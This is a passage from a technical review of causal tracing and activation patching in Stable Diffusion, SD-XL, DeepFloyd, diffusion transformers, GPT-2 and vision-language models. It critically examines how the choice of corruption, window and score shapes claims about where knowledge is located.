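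At least 12 of the 16 cross-attention layers come after the restored one, so most of the UNet had no usable caption. The researchers conclude that certain activations act as "signatures" for visual attributes, and that the model can bypass the caption completely when these activations are present.

The experiment is good evidence that the restored activations carry the object, because the later layers had almost no other source for it. "Completely" is slightly too strong, since the noise replaced the caption only in later cross-attention layers and the paper doesn't specify what the earlier ones received. The comparison with randomly chosen layers is also uneven, because restoring a layer nearer the start leaves more cross-attention layers without a caption. The paper presents the result as example pictures, without average scores.

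It also fits the explanation based on the picture in progress. If the restored layer supplies features of the clean picture at every step, those features already describe a vase, so the network can draw one without relying on the caption. That would explain the recovery regardless of where the UNet stores its knowledge of vases.

### What "distributed" means

Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the UNet is distributed. The program restores one layer at a time, so each causal state is a layer that brought the attribute back by itself. The experiment did not find that each layer holds a piece of, for example, Van Gogh's style and that the model needs all the pieces.

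Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, so it can find a layer that holds all the knowledge needed, even if other layers hold it too, but it misses knowledge divided among layers. If Van Gogh's style were divided among ten layers and the picture needed all ten, restoring any one of them would do little, and the trace might show no causal states at all.

The distinction also matters for adding up effects. When several layers can each recover most of the lost score, their separate effects sum to more than the total effect. Vig and colleagues found the opposite for single neurons in GPT-2, whose separate effects summed to a small fraction of their joint effect. One could call either pattern "distributed", but if several layers carry the same information independently, the others might make up for a missing one, whereas they can't if each layer has a necessary part.

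Even "full copies" may overstate what the traces show, because the layers aren't independent. Information passes from each layer to the next, and from each denoising step to the next through the latent. One set of weights could add the swirls, and several later layers could then pass them on. Restoring any of those layers might bring back the style, so a trace with five causal states doesn't mean that the model stores the style in five places.

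*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) is a follow-up in which tracing failed to pinpoint knowledge in newer generators such as SD-XL and DeepFloyd. Its abstract states that knowledge in early versions of Stable Diffusion "diffuses throughout the UNet". That claim is about where knowledge is, whereas the traces measured which activations are enough to recover a picture.

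Basu and colleagues contrast their spread-out UNet results with those of Meng and colleagues, who found the strongest effects in a few neighbouring layers of GPT. But Meng and colleagues restored one vector at one token, once, while Basu and colleagues restored a whole UNet layer at every position in the picture and at every step. Restoring that much clean information could make many layers look sufficient. Some of the difference between "localised" and "distributed" may therefore come from the size of the restoration, and we can't tell from these two studies how much.

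### A single causal state in the text encoder

In the text encoder, Basu and colleagues found only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. It was the same for objects, styles, colours and actions. Restoring other layers, such as the fifth or sixth self-attention layer, generally didn't produce a picture that matched the caption. They found the same causal state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger text encoder with 46 layers by their count.

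The last subject token also mattered most in GPT-2 XL, and for a similar reason. "Gogh" is the first position where the encoder can combine both parts of "Van Gogh". But the strongest effects at that token in GPT-2 XL came from the middle of the network, mostly from MLPs, while in Stable Diffusion's text encoder the effect comes from attention at the very start.

Restoring a layer this early can show very little about where knowledge is stored. The noise is added to the word vectors, and the first self-attention layer is the first to process them, so restoring its activation recovers the painter's name almost as soon as the noise has damaged it. Another 23 layers of the encoder and the whole UNet can then process the prompt much as if it were intact. Restoring the word vectors themselves would bring back the full picture, but that wouldn't show that those vectors store Van Gogh's brushwork.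 The first self-attention layer is only one operation later, so restoring it may undo the damage before the model has retrieved any knowledge about the painter. This argument is based on the design of the experiment, and Basu and colleagues don't test it.

In GPT language models, states in the lowest layers lost their effect once Meng and colleagues froze the later MLPs, which suggests that those states acted through the later MLPs. The first self-attention layer of the text encoder may work the same way. To test this, one would restore that layer while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted outputs. If the style still returned, the case for knowledge in the first layer would be much stronger. Basu and colleagues report no such test, and the GPT result can't replace it because the two networks were trained differently.

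The researchers found just one causal state, which is harder to explain as early repair. If only timing mattered, restoring the next layer, an MLP, should work almost as well. The explanation may depend on what the program copies. The equations refer to a layer's activations. If that means only what the layer adds to the token's running total, restoring the MLP leaves the attention layer's corrupted output in place, and a clean MLP output might not make up for it.

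The first layer could also stand out because the UNet uses the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, whereas GPT computes its answer from the last token alone. In "a photo of a vase in the kitchen", the corrupted vector for "vase" affects the vectors of the words after it from the first layer onwards. Repairing it early leaves many layers in which the clean information can spread to those words. A late repair fixes only the one vector, after the noise has already reached the others.

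The first self-attention layer may still do something specific to Van Gogh. It has to combine "Van" and "Gogh", and its weight matrices could add some of what the model associates with the name. Basu and colleagues treat the layer as the place to change such associations, and they built an editing method called Diff-QuickFix around it. The traces by themselves favour the more modest reading that all the words in a prompt have to pass through this layer. That is much less surprising than one attention layer storing the look of a vase, the colour pink, the act of running and the style of Monet.

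## How the choice of corruption, window and score changes the result

The result of a causal trace depends on how researchers corrupt the input, how many layers they restore at once, and how they score the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Activation patching is the general name for copying activations from one run into another, and causal tracing with noise is one version of it. Changing one setting often flattened a peak or changed which components stood out.

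### Noise or a different subject

Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Noise with the same standard deviation as those vectors reduced the probability of the right answer so little that there was hardly any effect to trace. Noise from a uniform distribution and noise with the same mean and covariance as real token vectors also worked, although the effects were smaller. Corrupting the token after the subject as well left the pattern much the same. But all of these tests add random noise, which can produce vectors unlike any in the model's training.

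The alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Researchers restore activations from the Eiffel Tower run and check whether the answer moves from Kyoto towards Paris. Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs and used each prompt once as the clean version and once as the corrupted one. They traced GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token.

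Corruption with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the one Meng and colleagues had reported. With replacement, the peak was not prominent. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

One possible reason is that the two corruptions remove different information. Noise leaves the network with no usable subject, so a clean activation can supply both the general information that the subject is a landmark and the specific information that it is in Paris. Replacing the subject with Kinkakuji still gives the network a landmark, but one that supports the answer "Kyoto". The restored activation has to supply what distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from Kinkakuji and outweigh the evidence for Kyoto.

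Noise doesn't always give the higher peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, replacement produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, while on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. These results show that the height of a peak depends on the corruption as well as on the model, though Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the network's normal operation. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified many of the attention heads involved, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On intact prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John"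 with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads showed the same pattern with the names switched. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The type of corruption affects how much a restoration can recover. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought back the model's full preference for the right name after replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). A component can therefore score low in a noisy trace because the components it acts through aren't working properly. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacement wherever possible.

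Causal tracing copies activations position by position, so it works only when the original and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged inputs, therefore limited tracing to replaced and misspelled words and left out corruptions that delete words or insert distracting ones.

Researchers still use both methods. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses noise at three standard deviations to trace language models given irrelevant context. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, uses dataset averages or activations from altered formulas, because noise and zeros take the model outside its normal range.

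Basu and colleagues used noise to trace Stable Diffusion. A replacement trace could instead change "Van Gogh" to "Monet" and test whether restoring one layer turns an apple in Monet's style into one in Van Gogh's. Some layers that recover a style after noise might only be making the picture look like a painting again, and this test would help separate them from layers that carry something specific to Van Gogh.

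### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a single MLP had little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time, in a window from four layers below the layer plotted on the map to five layers above it. When they chose the best window separately for each fact, the average probability of the right answer rose to 23.6%, nearly as high as in the clean run. Choosing the highest of many results also favors those that are high partly by chance, so this figure probably overstates the effect of a typical window.

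A window blurs the map because neighbouring windows of ten layers share nine of them. If a single MLP produced the whole effect, ten different windows would include it, and the map would show a plateau ten layers wide, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers. The width of a peak therefore can't show how many layers are involved unless the peak is clearly wider than the window.

Restoring layers together can also produce a larger effect than the separate restorations add up to. Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each MLP alone, adding up the effects of neighbouring layers, and comparing the sum with the effect of restoring those layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the results were:

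| MLP outputs restored together | Height of the peak | 
|---|---|
| 1 | Weak peak at layer 15 |
| 3 | 1.40 times the sum of the separate effects |
| 5 | 1.75 times the sum |
| 10 | 1.59 times the sum |

Restoring a single layer gave a weak peak or none under every combination of corruption and score the researchers tried. They suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers has a larger effect. The layers may perform a computation together that none can perform alone. Restoring them together also stops corrupted information from passing through that part of the network. If only one MLP is restored, the next MLP still receives a partly corrupted vector and may push the answer the wrong way. Restoring a window overwrites the next MLP's output too.

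A peak from a ten-layer window is evidence about those ten layers as a group. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

The UNet traces avoid this problem across layers, but restoring a layer at every denoising step is similar to using a window over all the steps. The repeated restorations may together have an effect that a single one could not.

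### Vision-language models

Vision-language models show how much the choice of settings can matter. In a model such as LLaVA, an image encoder and a small projection network turn a picture into 576 image tokens, which the language model processes along with the question. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) traced how such models answer factual questions about pictures. Given a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", the model has to identify the tower from the image and recall that it is in Seattle.

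They first tried the standard method, adding noise to the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, here "this building". They found no causal states, even when they restored windows of ten layers. They attribute this to the number of corrupted tokens. Restoring one position repairs much of the damage in a text prompt, where the subject of a fact usually has fewer than five tokens, but it leaves almost all of the picture noisy when several hundred tokens are corrupted.

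Their modified trace leaves the picture intact and changes only the question, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" for the corrupted run. The question still makes sense, but answering it no longer requires the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" should fall. The program then restores clean MLP or attention outputs at one token position, for one window of layers at a time.

With this version, they found causal states in the MLPs of the first four layers of LLaVA, even with a window of one. A window of three gave more consistent results across questions. When the text of a question added a condition, such as asking for a film by "this director" from 2006, they needed a window of at least six to find causal states for the condition. These states extended into the middle layers.

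The modification changes both the kind of corruption (replacement instead of noise) and the tokens it affects (a few words instead of the whole picture), so the experiment can't show which change made the causal states appear. Corrupting only the words "this building" with noise, or replacing the whole photograph with one of another building, would help separate their effects.

The modified trace also tests something different, because the photograph of the Space Needle is available throughout the corrupted run while the question directs the model to the Taj Mahal. A restored output from an early layer might contain the link to Seattle, or it might only make the rest of the model use the photograph again. The researchers found that information from the image tokens reaches "this building" mainly in the first attention layer, so the early MLPs may well receive some information about the tower,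 but this doesn't establish that they supply the city. Freezing the later MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did for GPT, would test this more directly.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues also traced a text-only LLaMA model with the same language backbone, and found causal MLPs in layers 4 to 7, but only with a window of at least five. They conclude that the vision-language model uses less of its stored knowledge, because a smaller window is enough. This inference is weak because the window needed to find an effect depends on how much damage the corruption does and how much of it one restoration can repair. Both may differ when the corrupted words are "this building" next to an intact photograph rather than the name of the subject.

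*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compares corruption methods more cleanly because it corrupts the image in both cases, either by adding noise or by replacing the image with one that differs in one property, such as a goat instead of a puppy lying on grass. In both LLaVA and the older model BLIP, early and middle MLPs stood out when the image was replaced, but only the last MLPs stood out with noise. Replacement pictures made with an image generator gave a pattern similar to the one from existing photographs.

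They conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier work had also found middle layers to be important. That argument is partly circular, since much of the earlier evidence also came from causal tracing. Their experiment is strong evidence that the choice of corruption changes which layers appear important, but agreement with an expected result doesn't show which corruption identifies the right layers.

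Tracing can also work with noise on image tokens. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added noise at three standard deviations to all the image tokens in five models, including a version of LLaVA. They restored single attention or MLP modules and found 26 to 48 significant ones in each model. Those that supported correct answers were mostly in the middle and later layers.

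Their task was easier to score because the model only had to answer yes or no to whether an object was in the picture. They also tested importance differently, counting a module as significant if its effect differed enough between pictures the model got right and pictures where it reported an object that wasn't there. A module with a similarly large effect in both cases wouldn't qualify, so the significant modules aren't causal states in the sense that Basu, Grayson and colleagues use.

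Liu and colleagues also found that restoring a whole group of modules at once had on average only 0.32 times the effect of the separate restorations added together, the opposite of what Zhang and Nanda found for neighbouring MLPs. Liu and colleagues read this as redundancy, meaning that the modules carry overlapping information. Part of the gap could come from their formula, which adds the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their signs. Under this formula, two modules with effects of +1 and −1 would have a sum of 2 but a joint effect of 0, even if they carried no overlapping information. Some cancellation is likely, because only 61% to 83% of the separate effects in the group that supported correct answers were positive on pictures the model got right.

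### Probability or logit difference

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A trace can measure either the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

The choice affects one of the main findings about GPT-2 XL, the importance of the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLPs over all layers at that token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

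| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the corruption is noise and the score is logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last token. The last token's advantage therefore comes partly from using probability as the score.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the experiment with John and Mary, replacement reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no restoration could lower it by more than 0.03. Restoring one head known to oppose the right answer lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both known opposing heads, which logit difference still revealed.

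Scores that divide by a small number can create the opposite problem. Zhang and Nanda examined a score from earlier work on arithmetic that includes the term

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{restored}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]}{\mathbb{P}_*[o]}$$

where $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ is the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 gives 99, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which is about as large in absolute terms, gives 1. Replacement often makes $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ tiny, and with this score they found an extremely sharp peak that came largely from the small denominator. The researchers behind *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, also avoided a probability-based score in their traces, because it gave a noisy signal when the right answer was already unlikely.

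### The CLIP-Score cut-off

Basu and colleagues set their CLIP-Score cut-off for causal states separately for each attribute:

1. They chose ten prompts and generated pictures with individual layers restored.
2. People rated whether each picture was faithful to the caption, with only yes or no as options.
3. The researchers kept the layers that were causal states for all ten prompts, and calculated each one's average CLIP-Score.
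4. The lowest of these averages became the cut-off for the full set of captions.

This ties the cut-off to human judgement, but sets it at the average of the weakest accepted layer, so that layer could easily fall on either side of it on new captions. Because there are only ten prompts, replacing one or two could change which layer is weakest and move the cut-off for all the others.

Small changes in score matter because the scores cover a narrow range. When Basu and colleagues edited the model to update the US president, the score for a caption naming the outdated president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for one naming the correct president rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Changing who appears in the picture therefore moved the scores by only 0.05 to 0.07.

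The absolute difference in Basu and colleagues' original formula can also rank a layer that makes the picture worse above one that improves it. Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20, restoring one layer raises the score to 0.26, and restoring another lowers it to 0.12. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.08, so the second layer ranks higher. In practice, they used the restored picture's score alone, which avoids this but makes harmful layers hard to identify, because a score of 0.18 could be an improvement or a decline depending on the corrupted picture's score.

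CLIP-Score is also limited because it gives one number for the whole caption, so a picture can score higher for a clearer apple while its style stays wrong. It compares the picture with the caption and ignores the clean picture, so it could give the same score to two results that support different conclusions. If restoring a layer brings back the same apple in the same position, the layer may simply be copying the picture in progress. If restoring it produces a different apple in Van Gogh's style, that is better evidence that the layer carries the style in particular.

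CLIP-Score and early versions of Stable Diffusion both use a CLIP text network, so the score is also not independent of the generator. If such a network barely distinguishes two captions, the generator may produce an image that matches the wrong one, and the score may not reflect the mistake.

### Which findings hold up

Some components stand out whatever the settings. Zhang and Nanda traced a small model that completes Python documentation, using both kinds of corruption and three scores. Two attention heads stood out in all six combinations, and earlier research had identified them as the heads that move the right word into place. The other heads that stood out varied between combinations. On a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, noise and replacement mostly identified different heads, and Zhang and Nanda name only two that both methods found.

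A component's absence from a trace is much weaker evidence than its presence. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the sentence about John and Mary, they missed at least two of the three name mover heads with every method. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every method. The heads were equally necessary to the model's answer in both experiments, but only the second corruption disturbed the information they copy.

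For facts in GPT-2 XL, the evidence that MLPs at the subject contribute to recall is fairly robust. The sharp concentration in the middle layers at the last subject token is less robust, because it is strongest when the corruption is noise, the window is wide and the score is probability. In vision-language models, the layers that appear most important may be early, in the middle or at the end, depending on the task and the settings.

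The most secure finding in Stable Diffusion is that restoring a single layer can bring back a style or an object, because this is visible in the example pictures. The number of causal states, their density in each part of the UNet and the exact differences between attributes are much less certain because they all depend on the cut-off.

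## Newer image generators, and finding layers by changing the prompt they receive

The findings from tracing Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not generalize well to later models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies the same tracing to four more generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney (a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on Midjourney images), SD-XL and DeepFloyd. SD-XL and DeepFloyd lacked the single causal state found in the earlier model's text encoder, and their UNets had few causal states or none.

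| Model | Text encoder | Causal states in the UNet | Single causal state in the text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One CLIP network | Many | Yes |
| SD-XL | Two CLIP networks | About 5% of layers | No |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No strong ones | No |

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues give no percentages for the older models to compare with the 5%. They describe the causal states of SD-XL as "extremely sparse" in the main text but "slightly sparse" in an appendix caption.

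They attribute the text-encoder result to the choice of encoder, arguing that a single causal state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. This fits every model they traced, but they traced only a handful, and SD-XL and DeepFloyd differ from the older models in much besides the encoder. They also don't test why the encoder would matter, though there are plausible reasons. In SD-XL, two encoders process the prompt, so repairing a layer in one may leave the other passing a garbled "Van Gogh" to the UNet. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, every token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the encoder doesn't have to combine the parts of the name at "Gogh". The researchers use this two-way attention to explain why their weight edits failed on DeepFloyd.

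The encoder doesn't obviously explain the UNet results. Size may be part of the reason for SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers compared with 16 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each layer is a smaller part of the larger network, so restoring one probably repairs less. DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest, so the knowledge is somewhere in the model. The trace showed only that restoring one layer at a time wasn't enough to bring the dog back.

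### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues replaced causal tracing with a method they call LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different encoded prompt from the rest and checks whether the picture changes. It uses neither noise nor restoration. In a UNet, every cross-attention layer normally receives the same encoded prompt and multiplies it by two weight matrices. One produces "keys", which help set how much weight each location in the picture gives to each word, and the other produces "values", the information that the location receives from the word.

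For Van Gogh's style, the procedure is as follows.

1. The researchers write captions that name the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a counterpart for each that leaves it out, such as "a painting".
2. They choose a block size $m$ and begin with the first $m$ cross-attention layers.
3. The model draws the picture. The $m$ chosen layers receive the counterpart, and all the other layers receive the original caption.
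4. CLIP scores the picture against the original caption, and the program averages the scores over all captions.
5. The block slides along by one layer, and the program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the last layer.
6. The block with the lowest average is the best candidate of that size. If its score is below a set threshold, the search ends. Otherwise $m$ goes up by one.

With $M$ cross-attention layers and $N$ captions, the best block of size $m$ starts at layer

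$$j^* = \arg\min_{1 \le j \le M-m+1} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\left(x_i^{(j)}, c_i\right)$$

where $x_i^{(j)}$ is the picture for caption $c_i$ when layers $j$ to $j+m-1$ receive the counterpart. Facts need a small change. If the caption is "The President of the United States" and the counterpart is "Joe Biden", CLIP scores the picture against the counterpart, and the highest average wins. The researchers call the winning layers "controlling layers".

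In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the block for style consists of layers 8 and 9. When those two layers receive "a painting", the model still draws a house because the other 14 layers receive the word "house", but much of Van Gogh's brushwork is gone.

The researchers chose a block size of two layers using a narrower test than the algorithm suggests. According to the appendix, they kept the start of the block at layer 8, enlarged it from one layer to nine for the Van Gogh house, and saw the CLIP-Score level off after two. For the other models, they tried block sizes close to the one that covers a similar share of the layers.

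### In what sense the effect is direct

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues say that LocoGen measures the "direct effect" of layers, whereas causal tracing measures the indirect effect. They mean that they change what a layer receives in an otherwise normal run and look at the output. This resembles the measurement that Meng and colleagues set aside in a footnote, which inserts one damaged state into an intact run.

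The name is confusing next to Pearl's definitions. Take the words "Van Gogh" as the treatment and the chosen layers as the mediator. In a LocoGen run, the treatment is present everywhere else, while the mediator behaves as if it were absent. Whatever style remains in the picture is Pearl's natural direct effect, the part that does not pass through those layers. LocoGen looks for the layers that leave the least of it. The quantity it maximises is the loss of style,

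$$Y_x - Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$$

which is the total effect minus the natural direct effect. In plainer terms, causal tracing asks whether one clean layer is enough to bring an attribute back, and LocoGen asks whether the attribute survives when a few layers don't receive the words for it.

Causal tracing and changing the prompt can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layers. Basu and colleagues found in 2023 that the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion were mostly not causal states, yet withholding a painter's name from two of them removes much of the painter's style. The name may have to reach those two layers for the style to appear, even if restoring one clean layer isn't enough to overcome the noise in the others.

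### The controlling layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report the following positions. Each number is the first layer of the block, counting cross-attention layers only.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |

The paper gives inconsistent block sizes. For SD-XL, the main text gives three layers for style and facts and five for objects. A figure caption also gives three for style but gives five for facts, and the appendix lists five for the whole model. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two for style, while the caption and the appendix give three. The starting layers are the same throughout, and even the larger size is only 7% of the cross-attention layers in SD-XL.

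The appendix lists the layers in order from the down blocks through the mid block to the up blocks. If the numbering starts at one, layers 6 and 7 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which control objects and facts, are the last cross-attention layer in the down blocks and the only one in the mid block. Layers 8 and 9, which control style, are the first two in the up blocks. So all four are around the narrowest part of the UNet, and the "style layers" come only two positions after the "object layers".

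OpenJourney has the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite its extra training. The researchers take this as a sign that location depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the locations could also be left over from the original training. A better test would compare two models with the same architecture, each trained from scratch on different data.

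The researchers also had five people judge 132 pairs of pictures, each pair showing an original and a version made with the controlling layers altered. They report that the judges verified the change in 92.58% of cases, but this used a low threshold, counting any rating above 1 on a five-point scale. Counting only ratings of at least 4, the figures were 87% for facts, 62% for objects and 38% for style. Only 14% of the ratings for style were a 5, which meant the style had been removed as far as possible. The judges saw no pairs with other layers altered, so the study confirms that the controlling layers affect the picture but doesn't show how much more they affect it than neighbouring layers do.

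LocoGen did find controlling layers in DeepFloyd, but they depended on the prompt. Changing Van Gogh's style required altering the layers from 12 onwards, and Monet's from 16 onwards. For facts, the controlling layers started at 12 for the US president and at 6 for the British monarch. DeepFloyd has no fixed set of "style layers", whereas Stable Diffusion seems to have one, and averaging over many artists would have hidden the differences between them.

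### Layers the search can't reach

LocoGen works only on layers that receive the encoded prompt, which are 16 of the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5's UNet. The other 54 (self-attention, residual and feedforward layers) have no prompt to swap, so the method can't rank them. Finding style at layers 8 and 9 is therefore no evidence that those 54 layers contribute little. They may well have different functions. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), summarizing earlier research, links cross-attention to the meaning of the prompt and self-attention to the spatial layout of the picture.

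The search was also limited to adjacent layers because testing every set would take too long. For a block of five in SD-XL, there are 66 adjacent blocks but about 12.1 million possible sets. If a style depended on layers 20 and 45 together, a block of five could withhold the style's name from only one of them at a time. The search might then settle on a larger block or a weaker candidate without identifying the pair.

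### Written words in SD-XL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3

LocoGen doesn't work as it stands on dual-stream models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Their text vectors change from layer to layer, so a fresh encoding of "a painting" inserted at a middle layer would be unlike anything that layer normally receives. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with activation patching. The method runs the model on a second prompt, saves the text keys and values at every layer, and then generates an image from the first prompt with one layer's keys and values replaced by the saved ones. That layer then receives text vectors that have gone through all the earlier layers, but they also include whatever those layers added.

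The researchers asked which layers determine the word on the sign when the prompt is *A sign that says "STOP"*, a narrower question than where a style is located. Unlike style, the word can be checked against a right answer. Text-recognition software extracts the text from the picture, and an F1 score measures how well its characters match the requested word. The researchers avoided recognition systems built on vision-language models because these sometimes output a word that was suggested by the scene but wasn't in the picture.

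The layers that stood out were layers 55 to 57 of 70 in SD-XL, layer 17 of 22 in DeepFloyd and layer 10 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. The SD-XL layers are some distance from those that LocoGen found for style and objects. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen had found a different location for each prompt, but there was one strong layer for written words.

To find out what these layers use from the prompt, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues varied the scene and the word separately. When the patched prompt had both a new word and a new scene, the picture showed the new word but kept the old scene. In SD-XL, the match with the original scene was 0.727 before patching and 0.724 after. This is better evidence of specialisation than most studies offer, because it tests whether changing the scene leaves the picture the same as well as whether changing the word alters it.

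The scores for the words are less clear-cut:

| Model | Old word before patching | Old word after | New word before | New word after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.554 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.544 | 0.266 | 0.231 | 0.333 |

The new word scores above zero even before patching because different words share letters. In SD-XL, patching brings the new word close to the old word's original level. In Stable Diffusion 3, patching removes nearly all of the old word's advantage but raises the new word only about a third of the way to that level, so layer 10 seems close to necessary for the word on the sign but far from sufficient.

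Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues conclude that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in a picture (0.61%, 0.21% and 0.23% in the three models). The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the choice of word enters mainly through the layers containing those parameters. Patching changes which word the model draws, but it doesn't test which weights store the shapes of the letters.

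### Scoring the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei and colleagues wanted a method that works on any diffusion transformer and doesn't need a new set of pictures for every candidate block. They score each block by how much the words of interest add to the picture there. For word $j$ and image location $i$,

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}_{i,j}^{h} \, v_j^h W_o^h \right\|_2$$

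The block has $H$ attention heads. For head $h$, $\text{attn}_{i,j}^{h}$ is the weight that location $i$ gives to word $j$, $v_j^h$ is the word's value vector, and $W_o^h$ is the head's output matrix. Multiplying these three and summing over the heads gives the vector that the word adds to that location, and the score is the length of this vector. The researchers average the score over locations, prompts and starting noise, and rank the blocks by the result.

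This measurement is taken during ordinary runs, without any intervention. A long vector means that a block writes a lot about "Van Gogh" into the picture, but later blocks might cancel it or not use it. The causal test comes later, when the $K$ highest-ranked blocks receive a neutral phrase instead of the name ("a character" for "the Batman"). In FLUX, this test runs the neutral prompt separately and copies its text vectors into the chosen blocks.

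They tested PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). Their prompts covered 1,108 artistic styles, 50 kinds of unsafe content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. They judged the results using CLIP, a vision-language model that checks whether the attribute is present and, for styles, a network built to compare artistic styles.

The three models differed a good deal. In SANA, a narrow set of blocks ranked highest for most kinds of knowledge, while in PixArt-α the high-ranking blocks were more spread out. In FLUX, withholding the name from just two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP-Score of copyrighted characters. Animals were affected much less, and the researchers infer that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks. The neutral prompts could explain part of the difference between animals and characters, since a model asked for "an animal" will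 sometimes draw the right one by chance, but a model asked for "a character" will rarely draw Batman.

In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists, but the styles of Picasso and Van Gogh required more. The researchers gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by how many blocks their styles required and asked whether the groups matched known features of those styles. GPT-4o associated abstract and simple styles with few blocks, and detailed, textured styles with many. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a language model asked to find a pattern in lists of famous painters will probably find one.

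Removing Van Gogh's style takes about 12 of 28 blocks here, compared with only two of 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the two studies used different standards for removal. Zarei and colleagues count a style as removed when the effect is about as large as that of leaving the artist out of the prompt. LocoGen's threshold was on CLIP-Score, and its human judges seldom found a style fully removed. So we can't tell from these numbers whether Van Gogh's style is more spread out in the newer model.

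The researchers also compared their ranking with a search like LocoGen's, which tries every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α:

| Method | Drop in CLIP-Score | Drop in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Best run of six neighbouring blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Six highest-ranked blocks | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking is useful in practice because it achieves about 85% of the effect with roughly one twenty-eighth of the computation. It is weaker as evidence about location. The ranking could pick any six blocks and still did worse than the best six neighbouring blocks, so the blocks where a name adds most are not quite the blocks where withholding it matters most. The "brute force" search also tries only 28 of about 377,000 possible sets, including some that wrap around from the last block to the first, so a better set may well exist.

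The method also doesn't determine how many blocks hold a given attribute. Zarei and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of ground truth. Nobody has a diffusion transformer in which the true location of a style is known, so a ranking can only be checked against further interventions.

### Music generators

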